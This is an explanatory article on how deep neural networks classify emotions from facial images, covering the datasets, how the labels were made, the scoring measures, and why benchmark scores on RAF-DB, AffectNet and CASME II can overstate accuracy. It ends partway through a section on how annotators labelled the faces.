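# The Accuracy of Deep Networks at Recognising Emotion from Faces, and What Benchmark Scores Show

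## How facial emotion recognition works and how it is scored

Facial emotion recognition software takes an image or video of a face and returns an emotion word, such as "happy" or "afraid", or a score on an emotional scale. Many papers call the task facial expression recognition. Researchers have built it into driver monitoring, online teaching, pain assessment, advertising research and social robots. Most current systems are deep neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers that developers set by training on labelled examples. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 167 studies of such networks, and in 104 of them the main task was to pick one expression from a short list. Researchers compare the networks on benchmarks, which are public datasets with fixed labels and a fixed test portion. On RAF-DB, a popular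 benchmark of web photographs, the best networks now match the label on more than 92% of test faces. The meaning of that figure depends on where the labels came from and what the percentage counts.

### One photograph through the system

Take a photograph of a man in a restaurant reading the bill. He has drawn his brows together and pressed his lips tight.

A face detector, usually a separate program, finds the rectangle that contains the face and discards the rest of the image. A second program marks landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The network in *Multi-Region Ensemble Convolutional Neural Network for Facial Expression Recognition* (2018) used Dlib, a free software library that marks 68 of them. The software then rotates, shifts and scales the crop until the landmarks sit near standard positions, which is called alignment or registration. The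 standard sequence in *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a review of six networks, also includes a correction for uneven lighting. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017), the paper behind the dataset of that name, cropped and resized the faces for its network but skipped alignment.

The network receives a face image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses a 64 by 64 grid of grey values and a network with ten convolution layers. A convolution layer slides small filters, here 3 by 3 cells, across the grid and records how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter. The first two layers have 64 filters each. Between groups of convolution layers, pooling layers keep only the strongest response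 in each small neighbourhood, so the grid shrinks and each later filter covers a larger part of the face. Two dense layers of 1,024 units then combine the responses from the whole face, and a final layer produces eight scores, one per emotion.

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(x_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(x_j)}$$

Here $x_k$ is the score for emotion $k$, $K$ is the number of emotions on the list, $j$ runs through all of them, and $q_k$ is the resulting probability. Suppose the bill reader's face scores 3 for anger, 2 for neutral, 1 for sadness and 0 for the other five. The probabilities are then 57% for anger, 21% for neutral, 8% for sadness and just under 3% for each of the rest. The system returns the word with the highest probability, "anger", and a benchmark normally counts only that word.

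The probabilities always add up to one, so the network must divide them among the labels on its list. A man in a photo may only be concentrating, but "concentrating" is not on the list. The people who labelled AffectNet could choose "none" for a face that looked sleepy, bored, confused or focused, and they did so for 35,322 images. But the network that Mollahosseini and colleagues trained on the dataset had only the eight emotion classes.

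### Hand-designed features and end-to-end training

*Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild* (Li, Deng and Du, 2017) divides the process into three parts: acquiring the face, extracting features from it, and classifying the features. In older systems, people designed the feature extraction by hand. For *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010) fitted a deformable mesh to the face in each video frame and recorded the positions of 68 points, which gave 136 coordinates. They subtracted the coordinates of the same person's neutral face and added a standardised grey image of the face as a further set of features. They then passed the features to a separate classifier, a support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates two classes of examples with the widest margin. The classifier's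 errors could not change how the features were extracted.

*From Facial Expression Recognition to Interpersonal Relation Prediction* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2016) describes end-to-end training as optimising feature extraction, selection and recognition together. A single network takes in pixels and outputs a label, and training uses errors in that label to adjust every filter in the network. The term "end-to-end" is slightly overstated, since a separate program usually still detects the face.

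Training needs a single number that says how wrong the network is. For emotion categories this is nearly always the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^i \,\log q_k^i$$

$L$ is the loss, which training tries to make small. $N$ is the number of training photographs, and $i$ stands for one of them. $K$ is the number of emotions, and $k$ stands for one of them. The target $p_k^i$ is the share of photograph $i$'s label that belongs to emotion $k$, $q_k^i$ is the probability that the network gives to that emotion, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. When a photograph has a single label, $p$ is 1 for that emotion and 0 for the others, so only the labelled emotion's term is non-zero. If the bill reader's label is "anger", his photograph adds $-\log 0.57$, or 0.56, to the loss. If the label were "neutral", it would add 1.56. The loss rises steeply for confident mistakes,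 and a photograph would add 4.6 if the network gave its labelled emotion a probability of 1%.

The target $p$ can also be the share of votes each emotion receives from several people. Barsoum and colleagues tried this with ten people labelling each photograph. If seven people said the bill reader looked angry and three said neutral, the loss would be $0.7 \times 0.56 + 0.3 \times 1.56$, about 0.86, and it would be lowest for a network that answered 70% anger and 30% neutral. Networks trained on the vote shares were more than one percentage point more accurate than networks trained on the majority label, even though the test counted only the majority label as right.

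To reduce the loss, the training program calculates how the loss changes with each score. For a single photograph, the slope for emotion $k$ is $q_k - p_k$. With the label "anger", the bill reader's slope is $0.57 - 1 = -0.43$ for anger and $+0.21$ for neutral, so the program adjusts the network to raise the anger score and lower the others. It carries the same correction back through the layers to the first filters. Mollahosseini and colleagues ran through their training photographs 20 times in batches of 256, using varied crops and mirror images to keep the network from memorising them.

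*Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes a contest held partly to compare learned features with hand-designed ones. It used a new dataset, FER-2013, so that nobody could have tuned a method to it beforehand. The winning network scored 71.2% and the best entry with hand-designed features 67.5%, a gap the organisers called "not extreme". Even a baseline convolutional network with only its last layer trained reached 60%, and a group of such networks voting together reached 65.5%. The gap was wider four years later on AffectNet, which had roughly ten times as many training photographs. Mollahosseini and colleagues got 72% from a network and 60% from a support vector machine fed with counts of edge directions in small cells of the image. The two datasets differ in more than size, so the extra data may not fully explain the wider gap.

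End-to-end networks are harder to inspect than the CK+ system, in which an examiner can look up which number holds the height of the left mouth corner. Nobody assigned such meanings to the numbers inside an end-to-end network. People call these networks black boxes because users and examiners cannot read the steps from input to output.

### Six emotions, numbered muscles and two scales

The usual list of emotions comes from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who argued around 1970 that people across cultures recognise happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust from the face. Psychologists still dispute this. Most datasets add "neutral", which makes seven classes, and some also add contempt, which makes eight. CK+ also has seven classes, but its seventh is contempt rather than neutral. RAF-DB also has a set of classes for mixed emotions, such as "happily surprised".

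Ekman and Friesen also produced the Facial Action Coding System, which describes facial movements as numbered action units without labelling them as emotions. Unit 4 is lowering the brow, 6 is raising the cheeks, 12 is pulling up the corners of the lips, 23 is tightening the lips and 24 is pressing them together. A trained coder might record the bill reader's expression as 4+23+24.

Turning muscle codes into an emotion label takes an extra rule. Lucey and colleagues required unit 12 for happiness, unit 9 (a wrinkled nose) or 10 (a raised upper lip) for disgust, and both 23 and 24 for anger. They then checked for units that contradicted the emotion, and finally watched the clip to judge whether it resembled the emotion. They labelled 327 of their 593 video sequences this way. The man reading the bill would meet their criterion for anger, but they also note that a lowered brow can be part of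 attention as well as of negative emotion, so the muscle codes don't establish whether he is angry.

Labelling action units requires professional coders, who train for months. Barsoum and colleagues put the price of an online worker's emotion tag at one or two US cents, orders of magnitude less than action unit coding. This difference largely explains why the large datasets are labelled with emotion words.

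A third scheme replaces categories with two scales: valence, which is how positive or negative a state is, and arousal, which is how excited or calm it is. In AffectNet each scale runs from −1 to +1, and annotators rated a face by picking a point inside a circle. For a happy face, the labelling software showed a warning if the point fell outside the range of valence above 0 and arousal between −0.2 and 0.5. Unlike a category, the scales can distinguish a faint smile from a broad one. To predict them, Mollahosseini and colleagues replaced the network's final layer with a single output and trained it on squared error. They also counted how often the prediction had the right sign. If the true valence is +0.3, predictions of +0.7 and −0.1 are equally far off, but only the second mislabels a positive face as negative.

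### Displayed, perceived and felt

The label "angry" on a photograph can refer to three different things. The displayed expression is what the face does, the perceived emotion is what observers say it shows, and the felt emotion is what the person feels or reports feeling. For example, a man in a restaurant lowers his brow and presses his lips together. A waiter across the room says he looks angry, but the man says he was adding up the drinks and felt calm. Software that returns "anger" has identified the perceived emotion correctly but not the felt one. Software that returns the facial action codes "4+23+24" has correctly described the displayed expression without classifying any emotion.

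Georgiou and colleagues similarly distinguish recognising a displayed expression from inferring a hidden state such as felt emotion, pain or depression. They base this distinction on what the system is meant to identify, whatever form its output takes. A user therefore cannot tell from the output alone whether it is meant to describe an expression or a hidden state.

JAFFE, an old and widely used dataset, shows how much the emotion a person is asked to pose can differ from the emotion others see in the picture. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, describes how he and two colleagues made it in 1996. They gave ten Japanese women emotion words to pose without coaching, and each woman triggered the shutter herself while watching her reflection. Sixty other Japanese women then rated every picture for six emotions. When the requested pose was happiness, the raters scored happiness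 highest every time. When it was fear, they scored fear highest for only 25% of the pictures, surprise for 31% and disgust for 28%. Each file is labelled with the requested pose, so a network trained and tested on those labels is marked correct for answering "fear" even when the raters saw surprise. Lyons says the team never claimed to have captured felt emotion.

Mixing up the targets led to an early false claim. A visiting researcher trained a small neural network on the JAFFE images, compared its hit rate with how often the raters matched the requested poses, and concluded that the network outperformed humans. Lyons objected that the network had been trained on the pose labels, which the raters had never seen. Images of the same woman, one of ten in the set, could also appear in both training and testing. A later study that tested on people not used in training found a significantly lower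 hit rate.

### The datasets

Much of the evidence on these systems comes from seven datasets. Two are posed, meaning that people made the expressions on request in a laboratory. The other five are in-the-wild datasets, gathered from the web.

| Dataset | Size | Setting | Classes | Who or what supplied the labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 593 sequences of 123 people; 327 with an emotion label | Posed | 7 (six emotions, contempt) | Trained action-unit coders, then a visual check by emotion researchers | Lucey and colleagues |
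| JAFFE | 213 images of 10 women | Posed | 7 (six emotions, neutral) | The requested pose; separate ratings by 60 women | Lyons |
| FER-2013 | 35,887 images | In the wild | 7 (six emotions, neutral) | Search keywords; people removed mismatches | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| FER+ | The FER-2013 images with new labels | In the wild | 8 (six emotions, neutral, contempt) | 10 online workers per image | Barsoum and colleagues |
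| RAF-DB | 29,672 images | In the wild | 7 (six emotions, neutral), plus 12 mixtures | 315 university students and staff, about 40 per image | Li and colleagues |
| AffectNet | About 1 million images; about 450,000 labelled by hand | In the wild | 8 (six emotions, neutral, contempt), plus valence and arousal | 12 hired annotators, one per image | Mollahosseini and colleagues |
| ExpW | 91,793 images | In the wild | 7 (six emotions, neutral) | Human annotators | Zhang and colleagues |

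None of these labels records what the person in the picture felt. CK+ labels come closest to recording the displayed expression, JAFFE's file labels give the expression the person was asked to make, and the web datasets' labels give the emotion viewers perceived. Images described as "in the wild" can also be posed, since people pose for snapshots and image searches return many photos of actors and models. AffectNet excluded well-known stock-photo sites because the poses there looked unnatural.

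The word used to search for an image is a poor guide to the expression in it. Goodfellow and colleagues collected FER-2013 by searching for 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", and derived the final categories from those words after people had removed the wrong images. AffectNet's annotators did not rely on the search word. Of the images found by searching for fear, they labelled 4% as fear and 29% as happy. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, with two annotators choosing the same category for about 61% of the images they both labelled.

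Researchers score a network by training it on one part of a dataset and counting its correct answers on another. FER-2013 has 28,709 images for training, 3,589 for tuning and 3,589 for testing; RAF-DB's basic-emotion benchmark has 12,271 for training and 3,068 for testing. For CK+, Lucey and colleagues recommended testing on one person at a time and training on the rest, which takes 118 rounds of training for the emotion task. ExpW was released without a training and test split. *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019) used only the 33,374 images in which the face detector was most confident and split them four to one, so its "ExpW" score and another study's may be based on different images.

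A score obtained this way is a within-dataset accuracy, meaning that the test faces came from the same search engines and were labelled by the same annotators as the training faces. Nearly all published comparisons report this kind of accuracy. Of the 185 values that Georgiou and colleagues tabulated by task, 184 came from training and testing on the same dataset.

### Accuracy, mean class recall and macro-F1

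Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of faces. Every face counts equally, so the most common emotions affect the score most. The web datasets contain many happy faces. In RAF-DB, 39% of the basic-emotion images show happy faces and 2% show fearful ones.

Two other measures give each emotion equal weight. For emotion $k$, let $n_k$ be the number of faces with that label, $m_k$ the number of faces to which the network gave that label, and $c_k$ the number it got right. Recall is the share of the labelled faces that the network found, and mean class recall is its average over the $K$ emotions:

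$$\text{mean class recall} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Recall ignores false alarms. The F1 score brings them in by combining recall with precision, $c_k/m_k$, the share of the network's answers for that emotion that were right. Macro-F1 is the average over emotions:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2c_k}{n_k+m_k}$$

Suppose a network is tested on 100 faces, of which 60 are happy, 30 neutral and 10 afraid. It labels 57 of the happy faces correctly and the other three neutral. It labels 27 of the neutral faces correctly and the other three happy. It gets none of the afraid faces right, labelling four happy and six neutral.

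| Label | Faces with the label | Network's answers | Right | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 60 | 64 | 57 | 95% | 92% |
| Neutral | 30 | 36 | 27 | 90% | 82% |
| Afraid | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The network labelled 84 of the 100 faces correctly, so its accuracy is 84%. Its mean class recall, the average of 95%, 90% and 0%, is about 62%, and its macro-F1 is about 58%. It recognised none of the fearful faces, which the accuracy figure does not show. A program that answered "happy" for every face would score 60% on accuracy but 33% on mean class recall.

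Real networks show the same pattern in a milder form. The best network Barsoum and colleagues trained recognised 94% of happy faces and 90% of neutral ones, but only 52% of fearful, 26% of disgusted and 4% of contemptuous ones. Its average recall across the eight emotions was 63%.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Mollahosseini and colleagues trained one network on AffectNet as it stood and another with heavier penalties for mistakes on rare emotions. On the test set as collected, the first network scored 72% and the second 64%. They then removed faces from the test set at random until every emotion had the same number, which makes accuracy equal to mean class recall. On this balanced set, the first network scored 54% and the second 63%. The first might do well enough for counting smiles in a shop, but the second is the better choice for noticing a frightened patient. The names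 of the measures also vary between papers. Mean class recall often appears as "unweighted average recall", and "weighted average recall" is plain accuracy.

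## Results on the standard benchmarks and what produces them

The best accuracy on RAF-DB rose by about three percentage points between 2020 and 2022, but by only half a point over the next four years. The table lists the top scores that Georgiou and colleagues collected in 2026 for networks trained on fully labelled data.

| Benchmark | Test images | Highest score | Next scores |
|---|---|---|---|
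| RAF-DB | 3,068 | 92.57% (S2D and MHAN, tied) | 92.21% (POSTER++), 92.08% (MFER), 92.05% (POSTER) |
| FER+ | 3,589 | 91.62% (POSTER) | 91.17% (S2D), 91.09% (MFER) |
| FER-2013, official split | 3,589 | 74.09% (MLCNN) | 73.00% (Deep SNN), 71.53% (BReG-NeXt) |
| AffectNet, 7 classes | 3,500 | 68.37% (QWTR) | 67.74% (MHAN), 67.62% (S2D) |
| AffectNet, 8 classes | 4,000 | 68.50% (BReG-NeXt) | 65.08% (MHAN), 63.77% (POSTER++) |

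Georgiou and colleagues copied the scores from the original papers and warn against reading them as a ranking, because the networks differ in pre-training, image size and test procedure. Their table omits QCS, which scores no higher than the table's leaders. Its developers report 92.5% on RAF-DB and 67.94% on seven-class AffectNet (cited in Wang, 2026, *Faces or Models*).

The BReG-NeXt score on eight-class AffectNet looks odd. This 2020 network was trained from scratch on small images, yet it scores more than three points higher than every later network. An eighth class normally makes the task harder, and adding contempt lowers the accuracy of POSTER++ from 67.49% to 63.77%. On FER-2013, BReG-NeXt does about as well as the winner of the 2013 contest. Georgiou and colleagues report no difference in procedure that would explain the AffectNet result, so it seems safer to put the state of the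 art with eight classes at about 65%.

Scores on AffectNet are about 25 points lower than on RAF-DB, partly because the test sets have different mixes of emotions. AffectNet's test set has 500 faces per emotion, while well over a third of RAF-DB's faces are happy, and happy faces are the easiest to recognise. On mean class recall, which weights each emotion equally, POSTER++ scores 85.97% on RAF-DB and 67.45% on AffectNet. That gap is about 18.5 points, so balance accounts for about six of the 25. AffectNet's training set also has 134,415 happy faces and only 3,803 disgusted ones, which biases a network towards predicting happiness even though the two emotions are equally common in the test set. Label quality affects scores too. FER+ has the same photographs as FER-2013 with better labels, and its top score is 17 points higher.

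### How POSTER++ classifies a face

*POSTER* (Zheng, Mendieta and Chen, 2022) combined a photograph with its facial landmarks in one network. *POSTER V2* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) simplified that network into POSTER++, which needs 8.4 billion arithmetic operations per image, down from 15.7 billion.

The largest part of POSTER++ is an image network called the backbone. It was pre-trained, meaning that before any training on emotion labels, it learned to recognise people from MS-Celeb-1M, a web collection of celebrity photographs labelled by name. *Double Trouble* (2024) examined a cleaned version of the collection with 6,464,016 images, more than 500 times as many as RAF-DB's training portion. A network that can tell two actors apart has filters that respond to eyelids, lips and folds of skin, and these filters are also useful for recognising expressions. POSTER++ has 43.7 million adjustable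 numbers by its developers' count, so without pre-training it could simply memorise the 12,271 labelled faces in RAF-DB's training portion.

A second, smaller network finds the landmarks. Mao and colleagues froze it, so training on emotions leaves it unchanged. Its job is to direct the image network to the informative parts of the face, through a calculation called cross-attention:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q\,k^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)v$$

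The network divides the grid of image features into windows and does this calculation separately in each. Every patch in a window has a key $k$, a list of $d$ numbers that the network matches against queries, and a value $v$, which holds the information to pass on. The queries $q$ come from the landmark features. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a workable range, and $b$ is a learned adjustment for the positions of the patches. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

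For the man reading the restaurant bill, a window of four patches might cover his forehead. A query from the landmarks at his brows scores 2 on the patch with the crease between them and 0 on the three patches of smooth skin. The crease patch then gets a weight of 71% and each smooth patch about 10%, so the output mostly describes the crease.

POSTER++ does this at three levels of detail, from fine texture to large regions of the face. A small transformer, a module that can compare all the features with one another, then merges the three levels, and the final layer scores the emotions.

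During training, developers augment the data by mirroring some photographs, as Mollahosseini and colleagues did, and blanking out random rectangles in others. Blanking makes the network less likely to rely on a single region such as the mouth. Mao and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data on a single graphics card.

Networks also score higher on RAF-DB because its training and test faces share a source and a group of annotators. This lets a network use patterns specific to the dataset, such as how often faces are happy, how annotators label a faint smile, or how closely the software crops the face. Wang found that networks trained on RAF-DB lose accuracy quickly when the crop is looser than in their training images, even though a looser crop doesn't change the expression. Accuracy usually falls on other datasets as well.

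### What each part adds

In an ablation, developers estimate how much a part of a network contributes by removing it, retraining the network and comparing scores. Zheng and colleagues ran an ablation on POSTER.

| Version | RAF-DB accuracy | RAF-DB mean class recall | AffectNet accuracy, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark features only | 80.08% | 72.21% | 49.88% |
| Image features only | 90.51% | 82.73% | 64.95% |
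| Both, joined without cross-attention | 91.00% | 84.64% | 65.06% |
| Both, with cross-attention | 91.63% | 85.01% | 65.35% |
| Full POSTER, with three levels of detail | 92.05% | 86.03% | 67.31% |

Georgiou and colleagues attribute the drop from 92.05% to 90.51% on RAF-DB to the loss of the landmarks, but the image-only version also lacks the three levels of detail. Row by row, the table shows that landmarks and cross-attention together add 1.12 points on RAF-DB but only 0.40 on AffectNet, so landmarks contribute little on AffectNet. The levels of detail add the remaining 0.42 points on RAF-DB and 1.96 on AffectNet.

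Mao and colleagues ran similar comparisons for POSTER++. Replacing cross-attention with simple merging of the two kinds of features lowered accuracy by 0.82 points on RAF-DB and 1.14 on AffectNet. Using only the last level of detail lowered it by 0.74 and 0.98 points. The parts that give these networks their names thus add about a point each, and an ordinary network that takes only the image as input gets above 90%.

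The POSTER table cannot show how much pre-training contributes, because every version that uses the image starts from the pre-trained backbone, but experiments on video give some indication. Georgiou and colleagues cite a comparison on DFEW, a benchmark of 16,372 clips, in which the same network reached 70.61% accuracy after pre-training on general action videos and 74.60% after pre-training on videos of people talking. Another network, S2D, scored 70.91% on one part of DFEW when it started from general photographs and 76.16% when it started from AffectNet faces. These gains of about four and five points are several times larger than those from landmarks in POSTER, although video is a different task and the gains may not be as large on photographs.

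Pre-training also complicates comparisons between networks. S2D ties for first place on RAF-DB at 92.57%, but that version was first trained on AffectNet's emotion labels. Without that step it scored 92.21%, the same as POSTER++. According to Wang, POSTER++ and QCS load the same backbone file, so these two leading networks differ only in what their developers added to it.

### The same people and pictures in training and testing

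A benchmark score is meant to measure performance on new faces. If information from the test faces reaches the network beforehand, a problem called leakage, the score is too high. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) describes leakage in which the same people appear in both the training and test sets. It causes no visible error, and its typical signs are unusually high accuracy and hardly any confusion between classes.

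On laboratory datasets, researchers can prevent this by putting all of a volunteer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. This is difficult with web datasets because they generally do not record who is in the pictures. Georgiou and colleagues could not say how many people are in RAF-DB, AffectNet or FER-2013. For example, an actor with naturally upturned lips may appear five times in RAF-DB's training set and once in its test set, labelled "happy" each time. A network that has linked his face to happiness will get the test picture right even if it has learned nothing about smiles.

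Face recognition has the same problem. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) shows that some people in LFW, a popular test set, also appear in a training set derived from MS-Celeb-1M. Some of those celebrities are probably in the expression datasets too, so the POSTER++ backbone may have been trained on images of people who appear in its later test. That should matter less than overlap between the training and test sets of RAF-DB, because MS-Celeb-1M labels faces with names, not emotions.

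Copies of the same picture are a more direct form of leakage. In the cleaned MS-Celeb-1M, *Double Trouble* counted 885,476 images with at least one duplicate, about 14% of the collection. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found leakage in most of the image datasets it examined, both between datasets and between the training and test parts of one dataset. The networks it tested memorised near-identical images as well as exact copies. Expression datasets are also at risk, because web searches for emotion words can easily return the same press photo at two different sizes. But the MS-Celeb-1M counts do not show how many of RAF-DB's test faces have a duplicate in its training portion, and the effect on the 92% could be small.

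### Choosing a network by its test score

A developer who trains for 200 passes through the training images can choose among 200 versions of the network, one from each pass. The proper method is to choose using a separate set of images, called a validation set, and to use the test set only once, at the end. If the developer instead reports the pass with the best test score, part of that score is due to luck.

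In *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis*, Varanka, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much using test scores to decide when to stop training can raise a network's result. Micro-expressions are involuntary facial movements that last half a second at most. The researchers reran three networks from a 2019 contest on 442 clips of 68 people. The contest used a leave-one-subject-out test, as with CK+. One network, NMER, had reached a macro-F1 of 77.2, but its code stopped each round of training when the score on the test person was highest. Its score was 49.6 when the researchers either fixed the number of training passes or chose the stopping point using a separate part of the training data. The other two networks had not used test scores to stop training. When the researchers made them do so, their scores rose from 70.3 to 83.8 and from 71.2 to 77.4.

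Varanka and colleagues found eight papers whose public code probably has the same fault, and 22 that compare their own results with NMER's inflated score. The effect is so large because each person has only six or seven clips on average, and the program makes a fresh choice for each of the 68 people. Over many passes, a network will sometimes get six clips right by chance.

On the large photo benchmarks, a developer chooses once and on thousands of faces, so luck must raise the score far less. But developers can still choose a model using the same faces that produce its reported score, because RAF-DB's official split has only training and test portions, and researchers report AffectNet results on its validation set. Zheng and colleagues chose the number of levels of detail and attention blocks in POSTER by comparing RAF-DB scores. Their paper lists no third portion of RAF-DB, so these appear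 to be scores on the test faces. Some of the choices were very close, with three levels giving 92.05% and four giving 92.04%.

As a rough estimate, suppose ten equally good versions of a network have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of the ten will typically score about 0.3 points above their average. That is negligible beside a ten-point improvement, but it is nearly twice POSTER++'s lead over POSTER.

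Changing the split can have a larger effect. The highest FER-2013 figure in the survey by Georgiou and colleagues is 80.72%, for a network called FLEPNet. The table above omits it because its developers used ten-fold cross-validation instead of the official split. This method divides the pictures into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. If they pooled all 35,887 images, each round had about an eighth more training pictures than the official split allows. Pooling also mixes the official test faces into training, along with any duplicates. On RAF-DB, FLEPNet scored 87.56%, five points below the leaders, which gives little reason to think it is a better network than the rest. Both networks would have to be tested in the same way to determine how much of FLEPNet's 6.6-point lead over MLCNN on FER-2013 comes from the split.

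### How far apart the leaders are

Mao and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, give a single figure for each network and no margin of error. Journal reviewers have begun to object to this. In PeerJ's *Review History* for a 2025 expression-recognition paper, one reviewer wrote that the results "lack proper statistical validation" and asked for confidence intervals or significance tests. The reviewer also could not tell whether the paper used the standard splits. The accepted version added the statistics.

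For a single accuracy figure, the margin is easy to calculate. Let $\hat p$ be the accuracy and $n$ the number of test faces. The usual 95% interval for 92% on RAF-DB is:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} \;=\; 0.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{3068}} \;=\; 0.92 \pm 0.0096$$

The interval runs from 91.0% to 93.0% and contains all five leading scores. It covers only the uncertainty from the random choice of test faces. Training the same network again would give a slightly different score, which adds further uncertainty.

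The formula also treats every face as independent evidence, which is wrong if the same person appears several times. Wang's test photographs came from 171 people with 12 pictures each, so Wang calculated intervals by resampling whole people. Wang also ran a simulation in which there was no real difference to find. A test that treated repeated splits of the same people as independent gave a false positive 25% of the time, compared with 3% for a test based on people. RAF-DB does not identify people, so its true margin is probably somewhat wider than one point, but nobody can calculate it exactly.

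When two networks are tested on the same faces, the uncertainty in the comparison depends on how many faces one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are $m$ such faces, the 95% margin for the difference in correct answers is about $1.96\sqrt{m}$. Overlapping intervals for the two separate scores therefore do not fully settle whether one network is better.

The highest and fifth-highest RAF-DB scores differ by 16 faces, with 2,840 correct answers against 2,824. This difference exceeds the margin only if $m$ is at most 66. Since the better network makes 228 errors and the other makes 244, both would have to be wrong on at least 203 of the same faces. Networks with the same backbone may well share many errors, but 203 is nearly 90% of the better network's errors, which would be a very high overlap. We cannot tell from the accuracy figures whether the two networks share that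 many.

The published results for each emotion allow a firmer comparison of POSTER++ and POSTER. Converted into numbers of faces, they show that POSTER++ gets eight more sad faces right than POSTER, three more happy ones, one more surprised and one more fearful. It gets five fewer disgusted faces right, two fewer neutral and one fewer angry. The two networks therefore differ on at least 21 faces, which makes the margin of error at least nine faces. POSTER++ leads by only five, which is within the range of chance. On mean class recall, POSTER is very slightly ahead, with 86.04% to 85.97%.

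Accuracy on the rarer emotions is estimated from few faces. For example, POSTER++ recognises 51 of the 74 fearful faces (68.92%) and POSTER recognises 50 (67.57%). By the same formula, the interval for POSTER++ is about 58% to 79%.

The seven-class AffectNet test has 3,500 faces, so an accuracy near 68% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The four best networks on this test, including QCS, are within 0.8 points of each other.

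Over the longer term, networks have improved on RAF-DB. The best of the 2020 networks that Mao and colleagues list scored 88.98%. The current leaders get about 110 more of the 3,068 test faces right. That exceeds the margin of error, which is about 44 faces even on a cautious estimate that ignores that the networks were tested on the same pictures. Some of the improvement may be specific to those pictures, since every new method has had to beat its predecessors on them.

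### A 99% score on micro-expressions

*AI Creation of Facial Expression Database for Advanced Emotion Recognition* (Ho, Khoh and colleagues, February 2026) reported an accuracy of 99.33% on CASME II, a dataset of micro-expressions, using VGG-16, an image network from 2014. The best accuracy that Georgiou and colleagues list for the standard leave-one-subject-out test on CASME II is 85.40%, from a network designed for micro-expressions.

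The number of emotions cannot explain the gap, because the preprint uses seven classes where the standard test uses five, which should make the preprint's task harder. One of the added classes, fear, has 127 images, about as many as two clips contain.

Ho and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a program that produces pictures by gradually removing noise, to make 15,464 new faces. These AI-generated pictures, mentioned in the paper's title, cannot explain VGG-16's score of 99.33% either, because the network was trained and tested on CASME II alone.

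The way the researchers divided the data is a much more likely explanation for the result. *A Review on Facial Micro-Expressions Analysis* (2018) describes CASME II as 247 clips filmed at 200 frames per second. Ho and colleagues took 17,124 still images from these clips, about 69 per clip, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. They do not mention keeping all the images of one person, or even of one clip, in the same set.

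If the images were split at random, nearly every test image had a near-copy in the training set. Neighbouring frames are five thousandths of a second apart. A frame in the middle of a clip has two neighbours, each with an 80% chance of being in the training set, so 96% of such test frames have at least one neighbour there. All frames of a clip carry the same label, so the network can answer correctly by recognising the clip from the person's face, head position and lighting, without using the movement of the facial muscles.

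According to the 2018 review, each recorded clip includes a few frames from before and after the micro-expression. If the 17,124 images include those frames, some images are labelled with an emotion even though the face shows little or no expression. A network with 99% accuracy would have to classify most of them correctly too, and it could hardly do so from the expression.

Keeping each clip entirely in either the training set or the test set would remove the near-copies, but would still leave other clips of the test person in training. *AffectiveNet* (2021) therefore leaves out one person at a time and rejects tests that leave out one video at a time.

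Ho and colleagues also trained a network, Inception V3, on only the generated faces, and it scored 99.48% on CASME II. The diffusion model that generated the faces had itself learned from CASME II, and the preprint does not describe holding any clips back from it. The generated faces can therefore carry details of the test images into training, so the score may not measure accuracy on new data. Varanka and colleagues had warned about this use of generated micro-expressions in 2022.

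Ho and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and preparation make their result hard to compare with others. Their comparison table includes two earlier CASME II results of about 98% and two of about 70%, and it is hard to attribute that spread to the networks alone. The way they split the images into training and test sets is the most likely reason for the 14-point gap between their result and the one on the standard test. Retraining VGG-16 with each person's images held out in turn would test this explanation.

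## How human annotators label the faces and how often they agree

The labelling of web photographs starts with a search engine. For FER-2013, Goodfellow and colleagues combined 184 emotion words with words for sex, age and ethnicity to make nearly 600 searches, and kept the first 1,000 images from each. A face found by searching for "enraged" stayed in the anger class unless a reviewer objected.

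For AffectNet, Mollahosseini and colleagues ran 1,250 searches in English and five other languages. Native speakers wrote the non-English queries, because direct translations from English often returned images of the wrong emotion. The twelve annotators practised on 200 images and went over the results with the researchers. They then gave each face one of eleven labels: the eight emotion classes, "none", "uncertain" or "non-face". Because time and money were limited, only one annotator labelled each image.

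Li and colleagues found RAF-DB's photographs by searching the image site Flickr for keywords such as "giggle" and "terrified". They gave their annotators an hour's tutorial and asked them to pick the most apparent of seven classes. The researchers collected 1.2 million labels in total.

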